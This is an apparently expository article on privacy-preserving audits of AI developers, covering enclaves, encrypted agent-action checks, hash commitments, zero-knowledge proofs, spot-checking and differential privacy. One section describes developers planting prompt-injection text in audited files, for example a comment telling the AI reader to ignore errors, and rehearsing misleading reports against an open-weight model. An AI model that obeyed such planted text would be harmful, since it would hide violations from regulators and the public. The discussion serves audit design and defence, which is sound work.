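Suppose that an audit with perfect reading has detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and separation s. The AI reader overlooks a real finding with probability m and reports a finding that isn't there with probability a. Detection becomes (1 − m)d + a(1 − d), the false-alarm rate changes in the same way, and subtracting one from the other gives

separation with an AI reader = (1 − m − a)s

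If m is 0.2 and a is 0.1, the deeper audit's separation falls from 0.45 to about 0.32. It stays above the 0.20 needed to deter the $10 million violation until m and a add up to about 0.56.

The incident reports show why the wording of the question matters as well. Suppose staff broke the one-hour rule in 10 of the 1,000 incidents at a compliant developer and in 50 at a violator, and the reader misses 20% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports. Asking whether any report shows a breach would not distinguish the two companies, because the reader would flag dozens of reports at either one.

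On average, the reader flags about 58 reports at the compliant developer and 88 at the violator. If its errors are independent, a pass mark of 72 flags fails about 98% of violators and 2% of compliant developers, a separation of about 0.96. The same reader would be almost no help in finding a single serious breach, because the separation between a developer with one breach and a developer with none would be only about 0.04.

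The good result depends on knowing the reader's error rate. If a compliant developer's staff write in a style that raises the rate of wrongful flags from 5% to 8%, the reader will flag about 87 of the developer's reports, and the developer will look just like the violator. Practice reports should therefore resemble the developer's own. Human auditors could also read the flagged reports in a clean room, which would remove many of the errors while keeping more than 90% of the reports private.

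*Auditor-in-a-Box* adds an appeal process. A developer can dispute a finding by correcting the record that caused it or proposing a further question whose answer would clear the developer, and the enclave then runs the check again. A public ledger records both rejected and successful appeals, so outsiders can see repeated attempts to find a wording that passes. The post assumes that a wrongly accused party will always have evidence to clear itself. That seems too optimistic for incident reports, since staff may never have written down the detail that would settle the dispute.

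### When the developer writes for the reader

The formula assumes that the reader has the same miss rate, m, at every company. But a violator has a strong incentive to raise its own. The crudest way is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in a file, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. If misleading records raised m to 0.6 for violators and left it at 0.2 for everyone else, the deeper audit's separation would be only about 0.10, too low to deter violations.

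Rowstron accepts that he can't prevent instructions planted in the files from influencing the reader, because the reader has to read the files to do its job. He answers that the developer would have to plant the text before the audit, which would make it part of a record the developer has signed. He checked with formal verification tools that a developer can't get a clean verdict from planted text without leaving this evidence. The auditor can also ask the reader whether the files contain such instructions.

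The evidence deters only if someone eventually looks at it, and the developer holds both the files and the key to the full account. A regulator would need a reason for suspicion or the power to open some accounts at random. Vague writing is even harder to punish. For example, the statement that staff "responded promptly" may mislead the reader about the one-hour rule without containing anything a court would call an attack.

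Shumailov and colleagues point out that an open-weight model makes deception easier to practise, because the developer can run its own copy and rewrite reports until they pass. *Auditor-in-a-Box* therefore suggests that the enclave pick one of several approved models at random, so that misleading text has to work on all of them. Each side could also add a filter that the other can't examine, as long as the filter can only read the records and release very little. The post reports no tests of either defence.

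The auditor sees the AI reader's verdict but not the passage that led to it. In Agentic Witnessing, a developer that is wrongly flagged can decrypt the full account and show where the reader went wrong. It has no reason to do this when the reader misses a violation, so the arrangement helps correct false alarms but not the missed violations that a dishonest developer hopes for. Encrypting a second copy of the account for a court or another arbiter would let them check clean verdicts too.

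### Checking agents' actions under encryption

An AI reader in an enclave requires both sides to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, avoids the need for that trust but is very slow. According to Duddu and He, language models running under cryptographic protection reportedly take hundreds of seconds for each word piece. A cryptographic system therefore has to replace the AI reader with much simpler arithmetic.

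*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SealCall, which takes this route. It checks an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email, before they happen. Software under the user's control converts the user's instructions, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. An outside audit service compares the encrypted list with examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. The user's software decrypts them and blocks the action if the highest score reaches a threshold.

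The service never sees the instructions, action, history or result, but it can observe the timing and size of requests and may learn more from what the agent visibly does next.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 actions from public datasets, some of which they had inspected while developing the method. They also tried logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on the same inputs.

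| | SealCall | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions caught | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| Safe actions wrongly blocked | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| Difference | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| F1 score | 0.840 | 0.913 |
| Time for one encrypted scoring | 0.176 seconds | 0.043 seconds |

The F1 score combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The F1 scores use a threshold chosen to maximise F1, whereas the first three rows use one meant to block at most 10% of safe actions. Encryption didn't change any of the 760 decisions that Luo and colleagues compared. A SealCall check took 0.66 seconds on average, including preparation but not network delays. The scoring step alone takes about 19 millionths of a second without encryption and roughly 9,000 times longer with it.

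Neither method seems to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. Luo and colleagues constructed 80 situations in which the same action was allowed under one set of instructions and forbidden under another, and worded each version in two ways. Neither method got all four decisions right for any situation. On the main dataset, a classifier given only the name of the tool the agent was about to use reached an F1 score of 0.846, compared with 0.812 for SealCall at the same type of threshold. Much of the apparent accuracy may therefore come from some tools being riskier than others. An audit of whether agents stayed within their instructions would need to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same tool.

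SealCall protects an honest company from an audit service that tries to see too much, but it doesn't protect the public from a dishonest company, because the company would hold the decryption key, receive the result and decide whether to act on it. The auditor has to receive some result for the audit to deter violations. The company could, for example, run the decision software in an enclave that reports how many actions it blocked and whether any went ahead anyway.

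## Cryptographic evidence that the right model and records were audited

An AI reader can judge every incident report correctly and still clear a developer that withheld some. In the earlier example, a compliant developer's staff broke the one-hour rule in 10 of 1,000 incidents. Suppose a violator had 1,040 incidents, 50 of them breaches, and deleted 40 of the breach reports before the audit. The auditor would receive 1,000 reports with 10 breaches, the same as from the compliant developer, so separation would be zero.

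A developer can likewise pass the audit with a careful model and sell customers a different one. Qu, Sun and colleagues note in *zkGPT* (2025) that service providers may deploy smaller models to cut costs. Outside evaluators have had no way to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

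A valid signature shows that a certain program, run on certain inputs, gave a certain result, but not that the inputs were true or complete. If a developer with 50 breach reports deletes 40 of them before the program runs, a correct program in a genuine enclave will count 10 breaches and the hardware will sign that number. The auditor also needs evidence that the developer committed to its records before it had a reason to change them, and that the audited model is the one on sale.

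### Fixing records before anyone wants to change them

A cryptographic commitment is a published value that fixes a file's content without revealing it. A hash can serve as one. To commit to a growing log, the developer hashes each new entry together with the previous hash. Here is an invented log, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Day | Private entry | What the developer hashes | Published hash |
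|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Agent 12 finished its task | The entry | 7a3f |
| Tuesday | Agent 31 contacted an outside server | The entry and 7a3f | c09e |
| Wednesday | Staff disconnected agent 31 after five hours | The entry and c09e | 51bd |

Suppose the developer deletes Tuesday's entry in December, before an audit. Wednesday's hash is then computed directly from Monday's and comes out as, say, 2e88 instead of the published 51bd. Anyone who kept the published hash can see that the log has changed. To hide the deletion, the developer would have to find different entries that produce 51bd, and nobody knows how to do that with hashes of normal length. The log is therefore append-only, meaning that the developer can add entries but can't remove or alter old ones unnoticed.

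Outsiders could still guess a short entry, hash the guess and compare the result with the published hash. The developer prevents this by adding random characters to each entry before hashing it. It must also publish the hashes where everyone sees the same ones. Otherwise, it could keep two logs and show different ones to different auditors.

For long logs, developers can arrange the hashes in a tree. They hash each entry, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To show that a particular report is among 1,000 in the log, the developer reveals that report and about 10 hashes, one for each round of pairing, while the other 999 reports stay private.

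The earlier a developer commits to its records, the less chance it has to alter or remove them unnoticed. In Agentic Witnessing, the developer hashes its files only when the audit begins, so it could have changed them beforehand. If the violator with 1,040 incidents had published a hash of each report on the day staff wrote it, the auditor would count 1,040 hashes and notice that 40 reports were missing.

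A commitment can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If staff write up only 10 of the 50 breaches, every hash still matches and the company again looks compliant. Commitments also give a violator a new reason not to write things down. Automatic logging helps because staff then have to disable the software to keep a breach out of the log. The auditor can also compare the log with records that the developer doesn't control, such as the server logs of a company that its agents contacted.

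### ZKAudit: proving an audit without showing the data

Commitments fix the training data and the model, but an auditor who can't see either still has to learn something about them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used such proofs to build ZKAudit, which works as follows:

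1. The developer publishes a commitment to each item of training data.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the items. Otherwise, the developer could choose an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The developer trains the model, proves that it carried out each step correctly, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
4. The auditor sends a question in the form of a program that takes the data and weights as inputs.
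5. The developer runs the program privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

To make a proof, the developer writes the whole computation as a large table of numbers that must obey fixed rules. For example, to show that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, the developer enters the quotient 3 and the remainder 2. The rules require that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is between 0 and 4. A false quotient of 4 would need a remainder of −3, which is outside that range.

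Software then encodes the table as polynomials, and the developer commits to them. If an entry breaks a rule, two polynomials that should be equal will differ. Different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so comparing them at a random point from an enormous range will almost certainly reveal the difference. The checker therefore needs only a few values, and random masking keeps these from revealing the secrets. In ZKAudit, checking one proof takes about a hundredth of a second.

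Producing the proofs is much slower. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, and a film recommender with about 1 million.

| What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|
| One training step on one image | 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision |
| A whole training run for an image classifier | From $282 (estimated) |
| None of 1,020 flower photographs resembles a copyright holder's image | $108 |
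| Where a film ranks among the recommender's choices, to within 5 or 1 percentage points | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| How the recommendations would change if training had been different | $8,456, mostly for proving two training runs |

The $108 copyright audit costs about 10 cents per photograph. Because the training proof links the data to the weights, the developer can't submit a clean dataset and train on another. But the test runs started from partly trained models, and the proof covers only the later training, so protected images could have shaped the starting model.

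A developer could also train a second model on pirated images, have it generate similar ones, and commit only to those. If the generated images differ enough from the originals, the audit won't detect the piracy. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against manipulated training data and that auditors must separately establish that the data are valid. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights.

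### How far proofs for language models have scaled

A ZKAudit certificate covers a particular set of weights, but customers also need to know whether those weights produced the reply they received. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that can prove a reply came from a given set of weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights and later attaches a proof to each reply. If the audit report includes the same commitment, a customer can check that the audited model produced the reply.

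Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

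According to Help Net Security, proving still takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time that ordinary software needs for the same text. The developer must also spend about 39 minutes preparing each model, and that preparation covers about 16 million requests.

A larger obstacle is that FlashProve doesn't prove the computation that AI services normally run. Those services use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how many requests run together. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve uses an integer version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every token.

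If a regulator demanded an exact match, an honest developer using ordinary software would therefore fail as reliably as one that had swapped the model, and separation would be zero, this time because of false alarms. FlashProve also offers a looser check that tolerates some mismatches, but it may accept replies from a similar, cheaper model. The alternative is for the developer to serve the integer version to everyone.

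*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes another proof system, measures how such a switch affects the accuracy and speed of models with about 30 billion parameters. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 points below the originals on two standard tests. The integer version of a third model, Qwen2.5-32B, generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request, and at 79% of its speed when handling 32 at once. But its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.3% higher than the original's. These losses seem tolerable for many services, though a developer would have to accept them for every customer, not just for the auditor.

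The two systems have different gaps:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | About 33 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No; about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |
| Covers random choice of tokens | No | Yes |
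| Detects a reply cut short | No | Yes |

FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, although Ticong reports that checking every token did not measurably change its speed. Sable's proofs cover whole replies, but it suits only models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next*, by one independent researcher, claims to cover ordinary floating-point services, including random sampling and hidden instructions to the model. Part of its zero-knowledge argument is still unresolved, and one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

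Speeds also vary widely between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve took 104 to 526 seconds on a 32-thread processor to prove GPT-2 models with a context of only 16 tokens.

Nobody is close to proving the full training of a leading language model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. For a sample of 512 tokens, proving the operations the paper includes took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. At the largest model's speed, proving a training run of 10 trillion tokens would take about 80,000 years on the same hardware.

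None of these systems is in commercial use for audits. According to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*, developers would have to publish a fingerprint for every model they release, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its own products. The team proved the protocol's security with Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code match exactly, so the software needs more scrutiny.

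### AFTune: checking a random part of the work

Checking a sample avoids much of this overhead. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTune, designed for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they can't see.

AFTune divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few training steps. While training runs at normal speed outside any enclave, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave checks the saved numbers against the hashes, repeats the computation in those blocks, and compares the results. Because the company must send the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick, it can't run only those blocks honestly and cheat on the rest.

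The enclave holds one block at a time, so the whole model doesn't have to fit inside it. This matters because training entirely in a processor's enclave is slow. Even ViT-Large, a fairly small image model, took about 31 times as long to train that way.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | 18% to 36% | 11% to 28% |
| Storage for 2,048 training examples | 131 to 201 GB | 179 to 304 GB |
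| Time to check one block | 21 to 76 seconds | 30 to 122 seconds |

Larger blocks reduce the extra training time and storage but take longer to check. They also make some attacks harder to detect, because the customer has fewer blocks to sample from.

If a violator tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of all blocks, the chance of detection is about

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

With 100 of 1,000 blocks tampered with, checking just 1% of them gives a 65% chance. Jin and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate detection rates for several attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The following figures assume blocks of four layers and eight steps:

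| Manipulation | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data | 20%, chosen from all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data | 10%, chosen from input blocks only | 97.8% |
| Changing 10% of the parameters | 50% | 50.0% |

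Sampling can catch cheating that saves a lot of computation, since a developer can't skip half its training in only a few blocks. It is likely to miss small, targeted changes, such as those a backdoor may require.

The 97.8% figure for replaced data makes sense if the customer checks 10% of all blocks, which would include about 85% of the input blocks. Checking only 10% of the input blocks would catch the attack just 19% of the time, because the 35.9% in the row above implies that the attack touches only two blocks.

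Jin and colleagues expect no false alarms for most of these attacks, because tampering produces a mismatched hash or a model of the wrong shape. With no false alarms, separation equals the detection rate. In the running example, deterring the $10 million violation requires a separation of 0.20, so the auditor would need to check only a fifth of the blocks, even if the violator tampered with just one.

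Changed parameters are harder to detect, because honest computers also produce slightly different numbers, so the enclave has to tolerate small discrepancies. In tests with 16-bit arithmetic, a violator could hide harmful changes to a model's replies within this tolerance. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic when AFTune checks replies, though services often use 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory. For fine-tuning, 16 bits seem to be enough, since successful attacks on the weights needed changes far larger than normal rounding errors.

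AFTune would give less assurance in an audit of a developer's own training. Its customers supply the training data and can hash them in advance, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know what the developer collected. The auditor could confirm that training used the committed data, but would need something like ZKAudit's similarity test or an AI reader to find out whether the data were lawful. AFTune also relies on an enclave at the company's site, which is exposed to the physical attacks already described.

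Other sampling methods check only replies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values behind a reply, then reveal a few that the customer chooses. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof by an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. But each check reveals some of the model's weights. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and detected every changed model, prompt or precision setting in its tests, with no false alarms. The checker needs a copy of the model, so checks on a secret model would have to run in an enclave.

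### What outsiders can check in services running now

Some companies that offer private inference already publish evidence about what runs on their servers. In private inference, a customer sends an encrypted prompt to an enclave, and only the software inside can read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how outsiders check these services by reading the public source code and confirming that the enclave's attestation matches it. Public logs preserve attestations and code changes, so an auditor can still find out months later what ran on a given day.

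Three cases from November 2026 show how this can fail.

- **Phala** ran a server in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. An attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. An outside developer had reported a similar problem before.
- **NEAR AI** ran the software it had published, but that software had a flaw. Its program for serving models accepts weight updates in a form that can contain runnable code, and NEAR AI had set no password on that route. A second mistake let outside requests through, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker used both to run malicious code inside the enclave.
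- **Venice** encrypted its replies, but the key that determined who could read them travelled outside the encryption. Anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key.

At NEAR AI, the attestation was correct but falsely reassuring, because it can't show whether the program is safe or what an attacker later made it do. At Phala, the attacker breached a server that the enclave's guarantee didn't cover. An auditor therefore has to confirm that every server handling customers' prompts has a valid attestation, since a log of valid attestations omits servers that have none.

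Publishing the evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the problem. A company called teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July and noted the missing password in August, but it missed the two flaws that made an attack possible. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, overlooked Venice's problem. According to Miller, much of this software is built on a common base that received one professional audit in 2025, and the rest has had none.

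An outside test can sometimes detect misuse that no log records. The security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers, and watched for anyone trying to use the secrets. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, then cut off three providers, apparently including Phala. An auditor could plant similar false data to test whether a developer keeps conversations it claims to delete, and leaving the misuse out of its logs would not help the developer.

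### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

| | Enclave attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Spot checks such as AFTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | The chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and the approved code | The cryptography and the checking software | The enclave, plus secrecy about which parts the auditor will check |
| Cost for the largest models | About 3% to 15% extra for ordinary tests; a third or more for tests of model internals | 72 to 94 times the GPU time for replies; full training is out of reach | 11% to 36% extra fine-tuning time on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters; untested on the largest |
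| Manipulation it excludes | Running different code, or weights other than those whose hash it signed | Any wrong step in the computation it covers, including a swapped model | Large-scale skipping or swapping, with high probability |
| What can still go wrong | Physical attacks, flaws in approved code, servers outside the enclave | False or incomplete inputs; mismatch with ordinary arithmetic | Small changes that the sample misses; false or incomplete inputs |

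Enclaves are the only one of the three that developers could use today to audit the largest models frequently at modest cost, but they offer the least protection against a developer that owns the machine. Proofs remove the need to trust the hardware, and a regulator could limit the extra computation by requesting them for only a sample of replies. Suppose it requests proofs for one reply in 1,000, selected after customers have received the replies. At FlashProve's speed, this adds roughly 7% to 9% to the GPU time for processing the same text. If the developer secretly used another model for 1% of a million replies, about 10 of the selected replies would come from that model, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 20,000.

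The developer would first have to serve the integer version of its model to all its customers. The regulator would also have to choose from replies that customers had kept, because a developer that supplied the replies itself could leave out the swapped ones.

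## Differential privacy: which violations remain visible through the noise

An auditor can use proofs and enclaves to confirm that a count is correct, but a correct count can still expose somebody, such as the user whose deleted account lowered the self-harm count from 412 to 411. Differential privacy adds noise to prevent this, but the noise also hides some violations, such as a single forbidden conversation, because the result reveals almost nothing about any one conversation.

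### A limit on every test

Call two sets of records neighbours if they differ in only one record. Under the standard definition, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use in *Urania*, a program that releases results is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible results,

Pr[result in E, given D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in E, given D′] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much changing one record can affect the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5% of its previous value, since e^ε is about 1.105. The calculations below assume pure ε-differential privacy, in which δ, a small extra allowance, is zero.

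The inequality holds for every set of results, including the set that leads to a fine. Suppose the logs of a violator and a compliant developer differ in one record. The detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f must then satisfy

d ≤ e^ε f  and  1 − f ≤ e^ε (1 − d)

The condition on the left concerns fines and the one on the right concerns acquittals. Adding them and rearranging gives a limit on separation, s = d − f:

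s ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

Under this limit, no decision rule can keep both false alarms and missed detections low, as *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) explains.

If the violation affects k records, we can turn one log into the other by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε), and kε replaces ε in the formula. At ε = 0.1, separation is at most 0.05 for one record, 0.46 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. Deterring the $10 million violation from the earlier example requires a separation of 0.20, which is possible at this ε only if the violation affects at least five records.

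A larger budget raises the limit but weakens the protection by the same amount. At ε = 5, separation for a single record could reach 0.99. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) notes that at this level an attacker choosing between two candidates for a victim's record might almost always choose correctly. No value of ε lets an auditor recognise one forbidden conversation while hiding every user's conversation from that auditor.

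### A doubled failure rate and a single grave incident

Suppose a chatbot's log contains 10,000 conversations. A compliant developer's model fails in 100 of them, and a violator's model fails in 200. One conversation can change the count of failures by at most 1, so to achieve ε = 0.1 the software adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/0.1 = 10. The noise exceeds x in a given direction with probability ½e^(−x/10).

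The regulator fines any developer whose noisy count is above 150. A compliant developer is wrongly fined only if the noise adds more than 50, which happens about 0.3% of the time (½e^(−5)). A violator escapes a fine at the same rate, so separation is 0.993. Real counts also vary by chance. If each conversation fails independently, with a probability of 1% for a compliant developer and 2% for a violator, the error rates rise to about 0.6% and 0.9% respectively, and separation is still above 0.98.

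Now suppose the violation is a single conversation in which the model gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The true count is 0 at the compliant developer and 1 at the violator. With the same noise and a threshold of 0.5, the regulator would fine 52.4% of violators and 47.6% of compliant developers.

| Extra failures caused by the violation | Limit on separation at ε = 0.1 | Separation of the noisy count | Smallest fine that deters a $10M violation |
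|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.049 | $205M |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.39 | $25.4M |
| 50 | 0.987 | 0.92 | $10.9M |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.993 | $10.1M |

Differential privacy therefore suits audits of rates and is nearly useless for finding rare events. An auditor could still search the exact records in a clean room and publish only noisy totals, because differential privacy limits only what is released from the room. That limit also covers public fines, because if a regulator issues a fine whenever a certain kind of conversation exists, the fine reveals that one does.

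### Whose data the noise protects, and for how long

The figures above are for a single conversation, but a user may have had fifty. If each conversation is protected at ε = 0.1, the user as a whole is protected only at ε = 5, which is hardly any protection. Liu and colleagues' system has this weakness, and they leave protecting whole users to future work.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) offers a solution in which the software adds up each user's contributions and scales any total above a cap down to the cap. One user can then change the count by at most the cap, and the noise has to grow in proportion to the cap. In the example, suppose the 100 extra failures affect 100 different users. A cap of 5 needs noise of scale 50 and gives a separation of 0.63, while a cap of 50 needs noise of scale 500 and gives only 0.10. A cap of 1 keeps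 separation at 0.99, but 100 failures that all affect one vulnerable user would then count as one.

The general limit also depends on the definition of a neighbour. Liu and colleagues allow only adding or removing a record, so altering one counts as two changes and the limit uses 2kε instead of kε. The counting example stays the same, because altering a conversation still changes the count by at most 1.

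Repeated audits of the same records use up the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues state that two releases from the same records with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined budget of ε₁ + ε₂. Suppose an auditor has 12 questions about the same 10,000 conversations and a total budget of 0.1. Each answer then needs noise of scale 120, and separation for the doubled failure rate falls from 0.99 to 0.34. If the auditor instead asks one question a month about that month's new conversations, each conversation affects only one answer, so every answer can use the full 0.1. This works only when the guarantee covers conversations rather than users, since the same users come back each month.

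Several auditors can also pool their answers. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes giving each researcher who studies an online platform a separate privacy budget. Ten researchers with budgets of 0.1 each would have a combined budget of 1 if they shared results, so someone has to track the total.

Violations affecting small groups are the hardest to detect, because the noise doesn't shrink with the group. Among 200 conversations in a minority language, a doubled failure rate might mean 4 failures instead of 2, and separation would be at most 0.10. *The Accountability Paradox* warns that noise can hide small but meaningful effects in minority populations, and describes differential privacy as unsuitable for reviewing individual decisions.

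### Who adds the noise

A developer that adds the noise itself can easily cheat. It can invent a number, and the auditor can't object, because any number might be an honest count plus unlucky noise. It can also keep drawing genuine noise until the result passes. A violator with 200 failures would need about 300 draws on average to get below 150.

One remedy is to have an enclave do the counting and add the noise. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe a Google system of this kind in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, the system proves that its servers run only privacy-preserving computations, and outsiders can fully inspect this processing. An auditor relying on such a system still has to worry about physical attacks on the hardware and about records that never reached the enclave.

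If each user's device adds noise before sending anything, nobody has to trust a central computer, but the total noise is much larger. At ε = 0.1, each device would have a 52.5% chance of reporting truthfully whether its conversation failed, and would otherwise report the opposite. An estimate from 10,000 such reports has a standard deviation of about 1,000 failures, compared with 14 for the noise in the central count. The doubled failure rate adds only 100 failures, so the separation would be about 0.04.

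### Noisy totals and synthetic people

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how privacy protection affects a real audit task. Their simulated auditor checks whether two models treat Black and white people differently. One predicts which people on parole will reoffend within three years, using records of 25,835 people released in the US state of Georgia. The other predicts which low-income residents of New York State have public health insurance, using survey records of 221,702 people.

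The researchers trained each model on 70% of its data and audited it on the rest, repeating this over 100 random splits. For parole, they measured the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. For insurance, they averaged the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. Both models showed fairly small racial gaps, so they also made versions with large gaps by reassigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

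The simulated auditor had one of three levels of access:

- **Scenario A:** only totals for each group, showing how many predictions of each kind were right and wrong.
- **Scenario B:** individual records with the model's predictions.
- **Scenario C:** individual records without predictions, so the auditor has to train a copy of the model.

Totals alone can have legal consequences. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used them to investigate the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the institute's analysis later served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

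In scenario A, the researchers added Laplace noise to the totals. For the versions with large gaps, the table shows how often the noisy estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval of an audit with complete data and no noise.

| People in the audit | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, all 7,750 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Parole, 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Parole, 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |
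| Insurance, all 66,525 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance, 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Insurance, 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% |

With all the data, noise at ε = 0.5 did no measurable harm. The low figures for 1,000 people are mostly due to the small sample, since a noiseless sample of about 1,550 people on parole did no better (50%) than 1,000 people with noise at ε = 1 (52%). Zaccour and colleagues point out that an estimate can miss the interval and still lead to the right conclusion. They found wrong conclusions very unlikely even with 1,000 people when ε was 0.5 or more. Their figures for small gaps are harder to use because those for 5,000 and 1,000 people are identical, probably through a copying error.

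Individual records gave the auditor more freedom but made the estimates easier to distort. Keeping only 30% of the sample reduced the share of estimates within the interval from 100% to 68%. When the true gap in the parole model was 7 percentage points, a quarter of the 500-person samples showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. A developer could also mislead the auditor by removing a few entries. Deleting 1% of the values of the five most important variables, only for the disadvantaged group, cut the share of estimates within the interval to 72% in scenario B and 25% in scenario C.

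Synthetic data did worst. Four programs learned the statistical patterns in a dataset and generated invented people with similar patterns. Fewer than 1% of estimates from the invented people fell within the interval when the real gap was large, and at most 8% did when it was small. Whenever there was a real gap, the synthetic data made it look smaller. Data from one program, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment, with identical confidence intervals, whether the real gap was small or large. An audit based on such data has a separation of roughly zero, even if the invented people look realistic.

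Zaccour and colleagues conclude that noisy totals are good enough for public reporting but should complement access to individual records, because totals don't show why a gap exists. Their auditor's task was also easy because it involved two large groups, a yes-or-no prediction and honestly reported data. Comparing twenty small groups would require data on far more people or a larger privacy budget.

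### Private summaries of usage logs

Unlike the auditor in *Access Denied*, who knew exactly what to count, an auditor of chatbot logs may first need to find out what people use the chatbot for. Anthropic built a system for this, described in *Clio* (2024), that uses language models to sort conversations into groups and describe each group. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Clio protects users by telling the models to omit personal details, dropping small groups (those with fewer than 50 conversations, for example) and having another model check the summaries. These safeguards carry no mathematical guarantee. According to Razeghi, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) showed that an attacker could get past them by adding conversations designed to draw out details from another user's chat.

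Liu and colleagues' system, Urania, does provide a privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to each group's size, and drops groups whose noisy size is small. It then counts keywords in each group, adds noise again, and has a language model write a summary from only the most common keywords. The model never receives a conversation, so it can't be made to quote one.

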